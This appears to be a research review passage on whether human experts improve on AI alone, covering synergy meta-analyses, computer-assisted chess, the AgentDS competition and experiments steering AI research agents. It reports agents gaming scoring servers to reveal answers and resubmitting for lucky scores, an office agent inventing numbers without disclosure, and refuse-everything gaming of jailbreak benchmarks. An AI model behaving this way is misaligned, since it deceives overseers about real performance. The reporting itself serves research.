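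Vaccaro and colleagues' manuscript originally included their own software experiments, in which programmers and non-programmers wrote HTML, the code behind web pages, with OpenAI's GPT-3. They removed these experiments after the first round of reviews, according to Nature Human Behaviour's *Peer Review Information*. One referee had found the first experiment less compelling than the meta-analysis, and another suspected that the newer GPT-4 had already eliminated the benefit of collaboration. The final pool does contain a little software work. *Better Together?*, by Weisz and colleagues (2022), tested people translating code from one programming language to another with an AI's help, and Vaccaro and colleagues list it among the papers that found synergy.

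The referee who brought up GPT-4 also objected to judging combinations by their average performance, because companies often keep people involved to catch rare failures, and "even errors at a 1% or 0.1% rate can cripple software systems". A combination could be less accurate on average and still be worth using if it prevented the most expensive mistakes. Vaccaro and colleagues accepted the point and recommended scores that weight each error by its cost. Their data cannot show whether people catch these rare errors, which inspectors are most likely to miss.

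### When people can learn how good the AI is

Participants in most of these experiments had little chance to learn when the AI was reliable. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) argue in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy* that this made the results look worse than they needed to.

Berger and colleagues re-examined the same 74 papers. For each paper, two of them recorded whether participants received outcome feedback, meaning that they learned the correct answer after making their decision. They used the original data on whether the AI gave an explanation, meaning any account of how it reached its output. In the typical experiment, people judged 30 cases in one session with no practice and no feedback. Only 10 of the 74 papers gave feedback, nearly all of them after every case. These 10 papers supplied 98 of the 370 comparisons.

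The team then estimated synergy separately for each set of conditions:

| What participants received | Average g | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| No feedback | −0.17 | −0.37 to 0.00 |
| Feedback | 0.12 | −0.28 to 0.34 |
| Explanations without feedback | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
| Explanations with feedback | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |

Feedback without explanations made no clear difference, while explanations without feedback were associated with a clear loss. Vaccaro and colleagues had found that explanations hardly mattered, as the average g was −0.25 with them and −0.21 without them. The reanalysis suggests that averaging concealed opposite results. An explanation may make a wrong answer more convincing to someone who never learns that it was wrong, whereas someone who sees the correct answers can start to learn which explanations to trust.

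This only partly revises the first verdict. Berger and colleagues used the same data and do not dispute the average loss, but they question whether experiments that prevent learning are a fair test of what people and AI can do together. Their evidence for positive synergy is weak, because the estimate for feedback with explanations rests on 24 comparisons and its interval includes zero. They have better evidence that feedback is associated with higher synergy when the AI provides explanations. The difference was 0.60, with an interval from 0 to 0.94 and a 97% probability of being above zero.

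No experiment randomly assigned participants to receive feedback or go without it, so the ten papers may also have had better results for unrelated reasons. Berger and colleagues repeated the analysis while accounting for each of the original study's other features in turn, and the estimated effect of feedback stayed in the same direction. But ten papers are too few to rule out every alternative, and the researchers call for experiments that vary feedback directly.

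In the three experiments for which the team had data on each successive decision, participants learned to follow a better-performing AI when they had informative signals to go on. Following the AI more closely would narrow the gap between the combination and the AI alone, but could at most close it. To do better than the AI, people have to learn which of its answers are wrong. Most papers reported only an average over all cases, including the early ones, so the pooled figures may understate how well people did once they had learned.

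An expert who has used the same system for months has had far more practice than these participants, but often gets worse feedback. Berger and colleagues note that late or noisy feedback impairs learning. A programmer sees a failed test within minutes but may need months to discover that the agent chose a poor design. Asking the AI whether it was right does not solve this problem. Stefan Herzog, who led the reanalysis with Julian Berger, pointed out in the institute's announcement that a chatbot's answers can also be wrong, so they are not independent feedback.

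### Combining answers and working together

Berger and colleagues also distinguish between statistically combining independent judgements and letting people interact with an AI's output. Synergy is well documented for statistical combination, as in the photograph experiment by Steyvers and colleagues, where a model weighted the answers. The average loss in the meta-analysis comes from experiments in which people interacted with the AI and usually decided for themselves how much weight to give its output.

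People often don't form their judgements independently when they interact with an AI. In 236 of the 370 comparisons, participants could see the AI's output while they were making up their minds. In only 114 did they decide first and then have a chance to revise. The success of statistical combination shows that people can know things the AI does not, even when they fail to improve on its answers in conversation. The pooled loss is therefore evidence more about arrangements in which a person sees the AI's answer and has the last word than about the value of human knowledge.

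For a repeated decision with a few possible answers, a team could avoid much of this loss by recording the expert's answer before revealing the AI's, then combining the two with a formula fitted to past cases. This is much harder in a long software or research project, because the expert and the agent seldom produce separate answers to the same question, and there may be no past cases with known results for fitting the formula.

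## Open competitions: computer-assisted chess and data science

Chess is the one expert field in which people worked with machines before the machines surpassed them and have continued to do so long afterwards. The results are easy to check, because every game ends in a win, a draw or a loss. Data science competitions also have clear scores, and the work is much closer to software and research. In one competition in October 2025, teams could use any AI tools, and the organisers later ran AI systems alone on the same problems.

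### Kasparov's experiment

In 1997 the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, lost a match to IBM's Deep Blue computer. The next year he devised Advanced Chess, in which each player consults a chess program, or engine, during the game. He played the first match against the Bulgarian grandmaster Veselin Topalov in León, Spain. They played six games, and each player had an hour per game.

Kasparov described the match against Topalov in *The New York Review of Books* in 2010. The engine worked out the consequences of each move he considered, so he could concentrate on strategy instead of worrying about tactical blunders. But Topalov had the same help, and they drew 3–3. A month earlier, Kasparov had beaten him 4–0 at rapid chess without computers (Hartston 1998, *Chess*). Kasparov concluded that the machine had cancelled out his advantage in calculating tactics.

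No engine played alone in León, so the match could not show whether a player with an engine outperforms the engine alone. The result does suggest that an engine can narrow the gap between two experts by supplying a skill in which one of them is stronger, but six games are too few to be sure.

### The amateurs who won in 2005

Freestyle chess allows any help, including engines, databases and other players. The Playchess server hosted a small event with very fast games in August 2004, then a much larger tournament in May and June 2005 with a first prize of $10,000. Some entrants let an engine play by itself, which gave the tournament a rough AI-alone comparison group.

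Two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won the 2005 Freestyle Chess Tournament under the name ZackS, using three ordinary computers. They beat teams that included grandmasters rated 1,000 points above them, according to ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005). Without computers, a player rated 1,000 points higher than an opponent has an expected score of more than 99%.

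Kasparov concluded from this that "weak human + machine + better process" was superior to a strong computer alone, and even to a strong human with a machine and an inferior process. People still repeat this lesson, and in 2016 Robert Work, the US deputy defence secretary, borrowed the idea for what he called "centaur warfighting".

Reports from the time support the first part of the lesson. The favourite was Hydra, a purpose-built chess computer in Abu Dhabi, whose team entered two versions. According to ChessBase's *Hydra misses the quarter-finals of Freestyle tournament* (2005), the version that played alone scored 3.5 points in the eight-round main event, and the one with a human operator scored 4. ZackS scored 6.5, a full point ahead of everyone else.

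ChessBase's *Scintillating chess in the PAL-CSS Freestyle tournament* (2005) reports that six of the eight quarter-finalists were titled players working with computers, and only one was an engine playing alone. That engine ran on a powerful four-processor server, but a grandmaster with a weaker machine outclassed it. In one game, the engine advanced its pawns to squares where they restricted its own bishop. The damage became clear more than 20 moves later, too far ahead for an engine of the time to calculate. The grandmaster may have planned for it all along.

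The two Hydras are the closest to a test of the same AI with and without a person, and their scores differed by only half a point. Even that comparison is unreliable, because the assisted version had twice as many processors and its team had installed it two days before the event without fully testing it.

The winners were weak chess players but experts at guiding chess engines, so "weak human" is also a misleading description of them. Stephen had played more than 10,000 engine games on the server. In ChessBase's *PAL / CSS report from the dark horse's mouth* (2005), the pair explained that they usually picked three or fewer candidate moves, either from their own experience or because the engines agreed on them. Each partner then explored different lines, and they compared the engines' evaluations of the most promising ones. They listed among their main strengths their opening preparation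 and their knowledge of how each engine evaluated particular kinds of position.

Stephen and his teammate won the final 2.5–1.5, with one win and three draws. In the game they won, Stephen had tested the opening in hundreds of engine games, and their key 16th move came from a correspondence game he had found months earlier. Seven moves later, nearly all the engines preferred a quiet pawn move. The pair played a queen move instead, because it would force their opponent to misplace his own queen before he could advance his central pawns. They successfully overrode the engines, but much of their advantage came from preparation before the game.

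The evidence that a better process beats a stronger player comes from one team's impressive result in a single tournament. An entry called ZackS, registered to Zackary, played again in June 2007 and finished 54th out of 112.

### Engines without people catch up

People had a larger advantage when they had more time. Arno Nickel, a German grandmaster of correspondence chess, in which players have days for each move, played Hydra in 2005 with help from other engines. He won both games against an older version in a six-month match. He then drew a five-month game against the 32-processor version, which had beaten Michael Adams, the world's seventh-ranked player, 5.5 to 0.5 when Adams had no computer.

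Nickel's rating in ordinary chess never passed 2128, far below grandmaster standard. Three games are a small sample, but they are good evidence that in 2005 a patient specialist using weaker engines could get better results than the strongest engine alone.

At ordinary speeds, the advantage of human-engine teams over engines alone was already shrinking. The second big freestyle tournament, in spring 2006, used a faster clock, and four of the eight finalists were engines playing alone. The organisers allowed more time at the third, that summer, so that people could analyse, but three engines playing alone still reached the tie-breaks. They lost there, though ChessBase's *Who will be the next Freestyle Champion* judged that "a different outcome was equally possible".

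By June 2007, about half of the 112 entrants were letting their engines play automatically. Nickel (2007), in *Mission Control takes over in Freestyle Tournament*, reported that one of these, the engine Rybka running on 32 processors, won the qualifying stage. Five of the ten finalists were engines alone and five were centaurs (humans playing with engines). Since the field was also split about evenly, human involvement seems to have made little difference to an entrant's chance of qualifying. Chess titles had also become much less of an advantage. None of the grandmasters qualified, whereas titled players had dominated the quarter-finals two years before.

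Vasik Rajlich and his wife Iweta, both titled players, still won the final, and the 32-processor engine came sixth (Nickel, 2007, *Rajlich wins Sixth PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament*). Vasik Rajlich had written Rybka, so he knew the program better than anyone and may have had a better version of it than his rivals. That makes it hard to say how much of the win came from human choices during the games.

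By 2017 the order had reversed. An engine won a $20,000 freestyle tournament that year, and the best centaur came third. Kasparov still expected in 2017 that a centaur with a suitable operator would beat the best computers. In 2018 the writer James Bridle went further, claiming that an average player with an average computer could beat them. The 2005 tournament offers some support for that claim about the engines of its day, but it is not evidence about those of 2018.

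### When nearly every game is a draw

Correspondence chess still allows engines, and its players have months to improve on what the engines suggest. If human judgement still decided games, it should show up here. CCLA, an American correspondence chess league, has published the results of the first 32 world championship finals. This selection shows how the share of draws rose as engines improved:

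| Final | Years | Draws |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1950–1953 | 25.9% |
| 10th | 1978–1984 | 43.3% |
| 15th | 1996–2002 | 35.8% |
| 20th | 2004–2011 | 67.6% |
| 25th | 2009–2013 | 75.0% |
| 30th | 2017–2019 | 93.4% |
| 32nd | 2020–2022 | 87.5% |

The dip in the last row comes from one player, who lost 13 of his 16 games. The other 16 players had 120 games among themselves, and at most four of those had a winner. Thirteen of the 16 beat the last-place player, so those wins did little to separate them, and a handful of games decided the title.

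The 34th final, which began in December 2024, looks even closer so far. *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner* (Tani, 2026) shows that players had finished 54% of their games by August 2026, all of them draws. Some of the remaining games may still produce a winner, since players can agree to a draw early but often need many moves to win. *Not all draws are the same* (Nickel, 2025) reports that about 98% of games in many tournaments are now draws.

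Frequent draws in computer-assisted chess don't prove that people contribute nothing, because draws become more common whenever play improves, with or without computers. The Spectator's *Lengthy Correspondence* (2022) notes that 75% of the games in the 1886 world championship match had a winner, compared with less than 25% of the slow games in Magnus Carlsen's five title matches, and attributes the change to fewer mistakes. If both sides hardly ever make a losing mistake, a person could find slightly better moves all game and still only draw, so the score wouldn't show a small human contribution.

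Organisers are now trying to give human skill more influence on results. In November 2025 Nickel launched a 78-game test of a scoring system by Venceslav Rutar, a retired physicist. A win earns five points and a loss none. In a draw, each player gets two points if they finish with equal material; otherwise the player with more material gets three and the other gets one. If the same players keep earning the extra points, that would suggest that skill still matters, although faster hardware could have the same effect.

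A person can still lose. The player who lost 13 games in the 32nd final was allowed to use engines like everyone else, so any advice he needed to hold a draw was probably available to him. When the AI plays almost perfectly, a human can improve very little and has many ways to do damage, as the override formula predicts.

Chess may also make human experts look less useful than they are in other work. Kasparov calls it "a 100 percent information game" because both players can see everything that matters. A chess expert therefore can't know a decisive fact that the engine lacks, like the professor's broken leg. Experts could improve on engines only by interpreting the same position better, and they lost that advantage as engines improved. A data scientist, by contrast, might know things about hospitals or banks that are not in the data.

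### AgentDS

In *AgentDS Technical Report*, Luo, Du and colleagues (2026) tested whether such knowledge still gives people an edge over AI. (This is a different team from the Luo and colleagues who built CentaurEval.) AgentDS is a set of 17 prediction problems from commerce, food production, healthcare, insurance, manufacturing and retail banking. The tasks include predicting which patients will return to hospital, when a food product will spoil, and which insurance claims are fraudulent.

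Each problem comes with a main table of data and extra material such as photographs, PDFs or customer reviews. The organisers generated all the data artificially and hid some of the information needed for good predictions in the extra material. In an earlier example of this method, the condition of a building's roof was visible only in pictures. The organisers checked that standard methods that used only the main table did worse than methods that also used the extra material well.

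The competition ran for ten days in October 2025. Teams of up to four people could use any AI tools and submit up to 100 sets of predictions per problem. Twenty-nine teams, with 80 members in total, made valid submissions.

The problems use different measures of accuracy, so Luo and colleagues converted each result to a quantile score based on rank. If n teams submit predictions for a problem, the team ranked r scores

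q = (n + 1 − r) / n

With 20 teams, first place is worth 1, fifth place 0.8 and last place 0.05. A team that skips a problem scores 0 for it. The overall score is the average of the six industry scores, each of which is the team's average score on that industry's problems.

After the competition, the researchers ran two kinds of AI-only entry. Five models each received a single prompt per problem and had to write a complete program without being able to run it. Three agents could run code, look at the results and try again, for up to ten minutes per problem. All three agents used the same model, Claude Opus 4.7. The researchers then worked out where each AI entry would have placed among the 29 teams:

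| Entry | Overall score | Place |
|---|---|---|
| Best team | 0.860 | 1st |
| MorphMind (agent) | 0.510 | 9th |
| Claude Code (agent) | 0.458 | 10th |
| GPT-5.5 (single prompt) | 0.415 | 11th |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (single prompt) | 0.391 | 11th |
| Julius AI (agent) | 0.382 | 11th |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (single prompt) | 0.325 | 11th |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (single prompt) | 0.216 | 14th |
| GPT-4o (single prompt) | 0.183 | 14th |
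| Median team | 0.156 | 15th |

(Two members of the research team are affiliated with the company that makes MorphMind, the highest-scoring agent.)

### What the teams did differently

Luo and colleagues read the teams' code and reports to find out why the best teams did better. The AI systems mostly loaded the main table, cleaned it in the usual ways and trained a standard model. Successful competitors noticed that the pictures contained useful information and extracted it with image-recognition networks.

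People also used their knowledge of the subject to construct new variables, or "features". In the healthcare problems, several compared patients' vital signs with medically normal ranges, and measured how stable the readings were and how well they recovered over time. Others added business rules, such as thresholds for credit risk. A model can find patterns in the readings, but it can't infer from them alone which values a doctor would consider dangerous.

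In several of the top teams, people diagnosed problems and the AI wrote the code. When a model did badly, a person looked for the reason and told the AI what to fix. For example, the test data might differ systematically from the training data, or the model's predictions might be off at the peaks.

Some competitors found that AI-proposed pipelines lowered their scores on data held back for checking, because agents built on several leading models kept suggesting complicated sets of features. They began to reason through each problem and form their own hypotheses before asking an agent to carry out a solution they had specified. A team that attempted all 17 problems found that features based on knowledge of the field consistently beat "blind automation", and that no AI-written template worked on every problem without changes.

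When a model did well on the held-back data but less well on the test, competitors sometimes suspected overfitting, which means the model has learned accidental details of its data that won't recur in new cases. They then chose a model with a slightly lower score that seemed more likely to do well on new data. Agents have trouble with this choice in other contests too. DrivenData's *AI Agents in Data Science Competitions* describes agents that built many versions of a model and then submitted one that did very well on the training data but worse on the leaderboard. Some human competitors make the same mistake.

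A few teams started with fully autonomous agents but abandoned them. One reported that its agents needed a lot of prompt-writing and were expensive to run, and that its results improved once people guided the work. These reports are the closest AgentDS comes to comparing the same AI with and without human guidance, but they are the teams' own accounts and concern the agents available in October 2025.

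### Does AgentDS show that people plus AI do better?

Luo and colleagues conclude that collaboration outperforms either humans or AI alone. The competition cannot show that collaboration outperforms humans alone, because no team had to work without AI. Whether it shows that collaboration outperforms AI alone depends on how fair that comparison was.

The biggest difference was time. The agents had 10 minutes per problem, or less than three hours for all 17, while the teams had ten days. Ten minutes is very little for training an image-recognition model, which may partly explain why the agents neglected the pictures. The teams could also make up to 100 submissions per problem to find out what worked on the test data. We don't know how the same agents would have done with several days and as many submissions.

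The single-prompt entries were at an even greater disadvantage with the extra material because their prompts named some image and PDF files but did not include the contents. The researchers also turned off the models' step-by-step reasoning wherever they could. These entries' low scores are therefore weak evidence of whether the models could have interpreted the images.

The AI had the advantage of newer models. The teams competed with the tools of October 2025, whereas GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 came out in April 2026. The best teams still won, which makes their lead more impressive.

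Comparing the best of 29 teams with a single run of each agent also exaggerates the gap, but luck cannot explain all of it. If 29 equally good teams had entered every problem and finished in random order, the top score would have been about 0.65. The winner scored 0.860, so it was almost certainly better than most of the teams. Its score shows what an exceptional team can do with AI, but an employer deciding whether to assign an ordinary expert to an agent needs to know how typical teams perform.

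Skipped problems count as zero, which distorts the comparison between typical teams and the AI entries. The median team scored 0.156, below every AI entry, even GPT-4o, a model from 2024. But a team that entered only the three healthcare problems and won all of them would score 1 for healthcare and 0 for the other five industries, or 0.167 overall, which is barely above the median and still below GPT-4o.

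A better comparison leaves out the teams that skipped a problem. The AI entries attempted nearly everything, so their overall scores show roughly what share of the human submissions they beat. MorphMind beat about 51%, Claude Code 46% and GPT-4o 18%. By this measure, the best agent did about as well in ten minutes as a typical team in up to ten days. Teams probably skipped the problems that suited them least, which would make the human submissions stronger than if every team had attempted every problem.

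The human teams were also expensive. Luo and colleagues do not report how many hours they worked, but even one person working for a few days would cost far more than ten minutes of an agent's time. A small gain in accuracy can justify the extra cost if the model will make millions of decisions about loans or insurance claims, but it might not for a one-off analysis.

The choice of problems limits the result further. The organisers designed them so that generic methods, which AI systems tended to use, would do poorly. CentaurEval similarly kept only problems that AI rarely solved. AgentDS is a good test of whether agents look beyond the standard approach, but it cannot show how often ordinary data science requires them to. The quantile score also doesn't show how large the differences are. A team can rank far above an agent with only slightly better predictions if many entries have similar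 scores.

The teams may also have relied less on private expertise than the phrase "domain knowledge" suggests. James Sargsyan, a master's student in computer science, won first place in healthcare, according to the University of Minnesota's *MS Student James Sargsyan Earns Top Rankings in AgentDS Benchmark Competition* (2026). Any medical textbook lists normal ranges for vital signs, and language models' training data almost certainly includes them. The agents may have simply failed to apply this information. If so, an agent given a short hint by a person could do much of what the teams did, and a better agent might not need the hint.

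This can change quickly. In single-prompt tests under the same conditions, with reasoning turned off where possible, GPT-4o beat about 18% of the human submissions and GPT-5.5 about 42%. Giving the AI more tools did not always help. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.391 from a single prompt, 0.458 in Claude Code and 0.382 in Julius AI.

Luo and colleagues released the datasets, so anyone can test newer agents on the same problems. They also recommend controlled studies that vary how much autonomy the AI has and how closely people oversee it.

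## Experiments that add human direction to AI agents

The AgentDS teams had far more time and many more attempts than the AI entries, so the competition could not isolate what the people added. A cleaner test is to run the same agent with and without human direction. Several experiments from 2025 and 2026 come close to this, with mixed results on whether direction helps.

### Nine agents with nine starting points

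Anthropic's weak-to-strong project of April 2026 included a test of adding human direction to AI agents. The researchers studied a strong model taught by a weaker one because people may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. The score, called performance gap recovered, runs from 0, if the strong model does no better than its weak teacher, to 1, if it does as well as it would after learning from the true answers.

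In the main test, the model had to pick the better of two chatbot replies. Two researchers tuned four methods from earlier papers and reached a score of 0.23 in seven days. Nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents reached 0.97 in five days, at a cost of about $18,000.

Some of the agents' methods were close to ones the researchers had tried. One of the researchers' four methods trained the strong model only on examples where the weak teacher was confident. One agent also started with the half of the examples where the teacher was more confident, but then trained on the full set with smaller adjustments, so that the model would keep what it had learned from the more reliable examples. The agent's method scored 0.68.

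Wen and colleagues compared two teams of nine agents, giving each agent in one team a different research direction to start from and giving the other team none. The directed team improved faster and finished with a higher score. Anthropic reports that the undirected team still reached almost three times the human score, which would put the team's score a little under 0.7.

The undirected agents did worse partly because they all pursued similar ideas. The researchers had Claude sort every idea into one of eleven families, such as self-training, in which a model learns from its own answers. They measured how evenly the agents spread across the families. The undirected agents soon concentrated on a few families, while the directed agents stayed spread out.

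Anthropic's researchers supplied the directions, but the agents still had to invent the methods, so the expert guidance was light. One direction, quoted in Jack Clark's newsletter Import AI (2026), was to combine weak-to-strong supervision with unsupervised elicitation, which means drawing out what the strong model already knows without using labels. The benefit may have come mainly from starting the nine agents in different places, which might not require an expert.

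Wen and colleagues also tried having Claude write a large pool of specific ideas in advance, which worked much worse. The ideas clustered around a few approaches, and many that sounded sensible failed in practice after the agents had committed to them. But Claude's ideas were also more specific than the researchers' directions, so vague directions written by an AI might have worked as well as the human ones.

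The comparison includes one team of each kind. Agents in a team shared their findings and code, so one lucky discovery could raise the whole team's score, and the nine agents are not nine independent trials.

More detailed instructions seem to have hurt performance. In development runs, agents with no prescribed workflow did better than those required to follow the researchers' fixed sequence of steps. When an idea depended on an untested assumption, agents following the sequence rushed through planning and into a full training run, while agents that could choose their own steps ran a quick, small experiment first. This pattern was consistent across many development runs, but it is preliminary because the researchers did not confirm it at full scale.

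The agents also succeeded in many directions that the researchers had expected to fail, so the researchers would have discarded some good directions if they had used their own judgement to shorten the list. Testing a bad direction wasted little time here, because each training run took less than two hours. An expert's sense of what will work is more useful when a single experiment takes weeks, even if that sense is often wrong.

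### Cheating, and methods that did not transfer

The 0.97 probably overstates how good the agents' best method was. The agents could submit answers to the scoring server as often as they liked, so they could keep whatever happened to do well on the test data. In an extreme case, an agent trained a model many times with different random settings, kept the luckiest version, and used it to train the next generation.

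Some agents cheated more directly. They changed a single answer and checked whether the score went up, which revealed the correct answer. On a programming task where the model was supposed to judge whether code was right, agents ran the code against tests and used the result. Wen and colleagues had predicted none of these tricks, and agents found new ones after the researchers patched the environment. The agents could triple the human score without human directions, but people had to inspect the results to know which scores were real.

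The researchers ran a fairer test of the agents' two best methods by applying them to new data, in mathematics and programming tasks. They adjusted the settings but not the methods. The best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on programming, about twice the score of the best human-tuned method on programming. The second-best method scored 0.75 on mathematics but made the model worse at programming.

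The researchers then tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, using the systems that Anthropic uses to train its commercial models. The result improved by half a point, which was within random variation. Anthropic calls this the agents' most effective method, but according to the technical report by Wen and colleagues, it had scored 0.78, so the method that scored 0.97 may never have been tested this way. The researchers suspect that the small gain was partly due to their implementation, because they tried only a simple way of asking the model which reply it preferred.

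### Thirty ideas from human researchers

The April directions were too vague to show whether an expert's ideas help. Chen, Wen and Kirchner tested this in August 2026 in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. They later changed the title to the more cautious *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. Their agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and tried to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour in small, openly available models. These included deception, sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief) and obeying instructions hidden in a document.

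Four agents first surveyed the published research. Five others then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours and shared their results. In each round, an agent read the survey and the current rankings, compared several possible methods, chose one, wrote it up and trained the model with it for about 30 minutes.

The researchers scored each method on three to five benchmarks, or standard tests. For each benchmark, they calculated how much of the possible improvement the method had achieved:

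(new score − original score) / (1 − original score)

A model that goes from 0.6 to 0.7 has closed 25% of the gap to a perfect score. The overall score is the geometric mean of the fractions closed on each benchmark, which for three benchmarks is the cube root of their product. A method that closes 80%, 50% and 20% of the three gaps scores 43%. A method that makes no improvement on one benchmark scores zero overall, however well it does on the others. The researchers also disqualified methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

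For comparison, 28 safety researchers contributed 30 ideas covering seven of the ten problems. They had to describe the training method and where its data would come from. They could use AI assistants to search for papers and write up the idea, but the idea itself had to be their own. A second expert checked every submission.

The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven problems. On jailbreaks, in which a user tricks a model into answering a harmful request, the best human idea closed 10% of the gap and the agents' best method closed 67%. On three problems, no human idea that passed the check on general abilities scored above zero. The agents could revise their methods, which the humans could not. They also benefited from luck, since their result was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

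Chen and colleagues tested steering in a separate experiment. Thirty teams of agents each started from one of the human ideas, and 30 others worked on the same problems but chose their own direction. The researchers told the first group to implement the human's method faithfully and then improve it. These teams could switch to another approach if it clearly did better after they had given the human idea a fair try. The two groups did about equally well.

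The researchers also tested whether several human ideas would help more than one. They ran 21 teams of five agents on jailbreaks. Seven teams got no human idea, seven got a single idea to share, and seven got a different idea for each agent. The teams with no human idea finished highest, though the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

The five different ideas broadened the search at first. The researchers sorted the methods into eight families and measured their variety in bits, where 0 means all recent methods belong to one family and 3 means all eight are equally common. Teams with five ideas started at 1.9 bits and teams with one shared idea at 1.5. The difference disappeared within about 20 methods. By the second half of the runs, all three kinds of team were near 0.4 bits, so most of their methods came from the same family.

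In April, by contrast, different starting points had kept the agents from converging and improved their results. The August agents used a newer model and began with a survey of the field, so they may have needed less help finding good approaches. They also received finished proposals from humans, whereas the vague directions used in April each pointed to a whole area of research. Convergence may also do little harm when the agents converge on something that works. Across the ten problems in August, variety declined slightly while scores kept rising. Because April's comparison involved only two teams, part of the difference may be luck.

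### Why the human ideas added so little

The agents may have been able to find similar ideas without help. On deception, the best human idea and the agents' best method both centered on training the model to give the same answer under pressure as it gives to a neutral question. AI judges rated how surprising the ideas were on a scale from 1 to 100. On sycophancy, they gave the human ideas 36 and the agents' winning methods 39. On power seeking, they gave them 41 and 42. The experts and the agents drew on much of the same published research, so an expert's idea would often repeat what the agents already had.

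The experts also had no part in the work after handing over a written proposal. They could not look at a failed run, explain what had gone wrong and suggest a change, as an expert working alongside an agent would. The experiment shows that these agents did not need a person to choose their starting point, but it did not test whether later corrections would have helped.

Both groups of agents also read the same survey of earlier research, most of it presumably by people. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* states that the comparison does not test whether human ideas help. When the researchers removed the survey from a run on sycophancy, the score fell from 29.4% to 20.7%. This was a single run, but it suggests that the agents benefited from human ideas in the literature.

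People also built and checked the tests, and this seems to have mattered more than the ideas. Chen and colleagues had one team improve a model's score on a single benchmark for resisting hidden instructions. The winning method closed 71% of the gap on that benchmark. Of three other benchmarks, it closed 69% of the gap on one and 2% on another, and made the model 12% worse on the third by the same measure. The researchers then had three teams work on jailbreaks, each with a different benchmark. All three improved on their own benchmark, but the average change on the benchmarks they had not seen was close to zero.

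A single benchmark can also reward unwanted behaviour. For example, a model can become harder to jailbreak by refusing nearly everything, including harmless requests. On one jailbreak benchmark, methods that failed a check for excessive refusal closed 80% of the gap, compared with 29% for those that passed. Without that check, the agents would have appeared far more successful. A researcher who notices this problem may contribute more than one who suggests a new training method.

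At $150 an hour, a human idea that took the full eight hours allowed cost $1,200. A team of five agents took an average of 6.4 hours to overtake the best human idea, which cost roughly $130 at about $4 per agent-hour, excluding the cost of the computers that trained the models.

The August experiment was harder to cheat than the April one. Agents submitted a trained model instead of a list of answers, they never saw the test questions, and a second AI read their code before it ran. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, the agent had resubmitted the same method to try to get a higher score by chance.

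The researchers also went further with a commercial model than the April team had, asking Claude Sonnet 5 to create training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger model. After about 60 hours, Sonnet 5's best solution had closed 65% of the gap to a perfect safety score, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8, which had been through Anthropic's full safety training. But the agent had optimised for the same kind of audit that produced the score, and the audit covered only the ten problems in the study, so the released model may be safer in ways the audit did not measure.

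### Hints for an agent that is stuck

Human help made a much larger difference in an experiment with a weaker agent. *The Agent's First Day* (Fu, Mei and colleagues, 2026) tests an AI agent as a new intern in a simulated office. The agent has to handle several tasks at once, attend meetings on time, and find information missing from its instructions, for example by asking a colleague where to find a manual. Its score is the share of checkpoints it passes.

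When the researchers gave GPT-4o increasingly detailed hints on some of the harder tasks, its average score rose from 0.24 to 0.83. Letting the agent learn from its own earlier attempts added only 0.04.

They describe two of the tasks in detail. In the first, the agent had to choose advertising channels that would reach as many people as possible within a budget:

| Help with the advertising task | Score |
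|---|---|
| None | 0.31 |
| The correct population data | 0.62 |
| The right method for choosing channels | 0.85 |
| Both | 1.00 |

The agent was supposed to work out the population data from maps, but it got the figures wrong. It also failed to recognise the choice of channels as a "knapsack problem", the standard problem of picking the most valuable set of items that fits within a limit. When given only the hint about the method, it ran the right calculation on the wrong data. The resulting plan was still wrong but scored 0.85, because the checkpoints gave a lot of credit for partial success.

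The second task was to plan a team outing. The agent scored 0.17 alone, mainly because it chose a date when people were not available. When the researchers supplied the valid dates and the necessary files, the score rose to 0.72. It stayed there when they explained which data to use, and again when they supplied the complete strategy. By then the agent knew what to do but could not calculate accurately. More advice could not fix that, although a person could have done the calculations or asked the agent to use a more reliable program.

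These hints came from people who already knew how to solve the tasks. Supplying the correct population data or the valid dates also did part of the agent's work for it. The experiment therefore shows how much an agent can gain from an ideal helper, and an ordinary expert facing a new problem would probably help less. The sample may also be very small. The two tasks' starting scores average exactly 0.24, the same as the overall figure, so the experiment may have included no others. (Their final scores average 0.86, slightly above the reported 0.83.)

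Newer models needed less help. Without hints, GPT-4o passed 19% of checkpoints across all the hard tasks in the benchmark, while Gemini 3 Flash, released in late 2025, passed 56%. Fu and colleagues did not test Gemini 3 Flash with hints, so we do not know how much they would have helped it.

### Dividing the steps

A person can also take over the steps that an agent cannot do. *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (Wang, Shao and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon and Stanford, 2025) compared people and agents on 16 office tasks, including data analysis, programming, writing and design. The researchers hired three qualified freelancers for each task, recorded how they worked, and ran four agents on the same tasks. The agents' success rates were 32.5 to 49.5% lower than the humans', but on tasks that both completed, the agents took 88.3% less time.

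The researchers then paired a person with an agent called Manus on data analysis work that Manus had failed alone because it couldn't navigate the folders to find the right files. In a second attempt, a person collected the files, and Manus did the analysis correctly, 68.7% faster than a person working alone. It is unclear whether this figure includes the time the person spent collecting the files.

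The person's help made it possible to complete a task the agent had failed, and the combination was faster than a human alone. But this was a demonstration on work the researchers knew the agent could not finish, so human help had little chance of making the result worse. The help also required little expertise. Collecting files is easy for an office worker, and an agent that could navigate folders would not have needed the help.

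In another demonstration, an agent had to copy figures from pictures of bills into a spreadsheet. It could not read the pictures properly, so it made up plausible numbers without disclosing this. When the researchers gave it a description of how a person had done the task, it looked at the bills one at a time and got the right answer. The same kind of description did not help Manus with the folders, because Manus could already identify what it had to do but could not carry it out.

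A human procedure is more likely to help an agent that does not know how to start. The agent with the bills had no working approach, and the procedure gave it one. Anthropic's agents in the April finding could already design good experiments, and the prescribed workflows held them back by stopping them from doing so.

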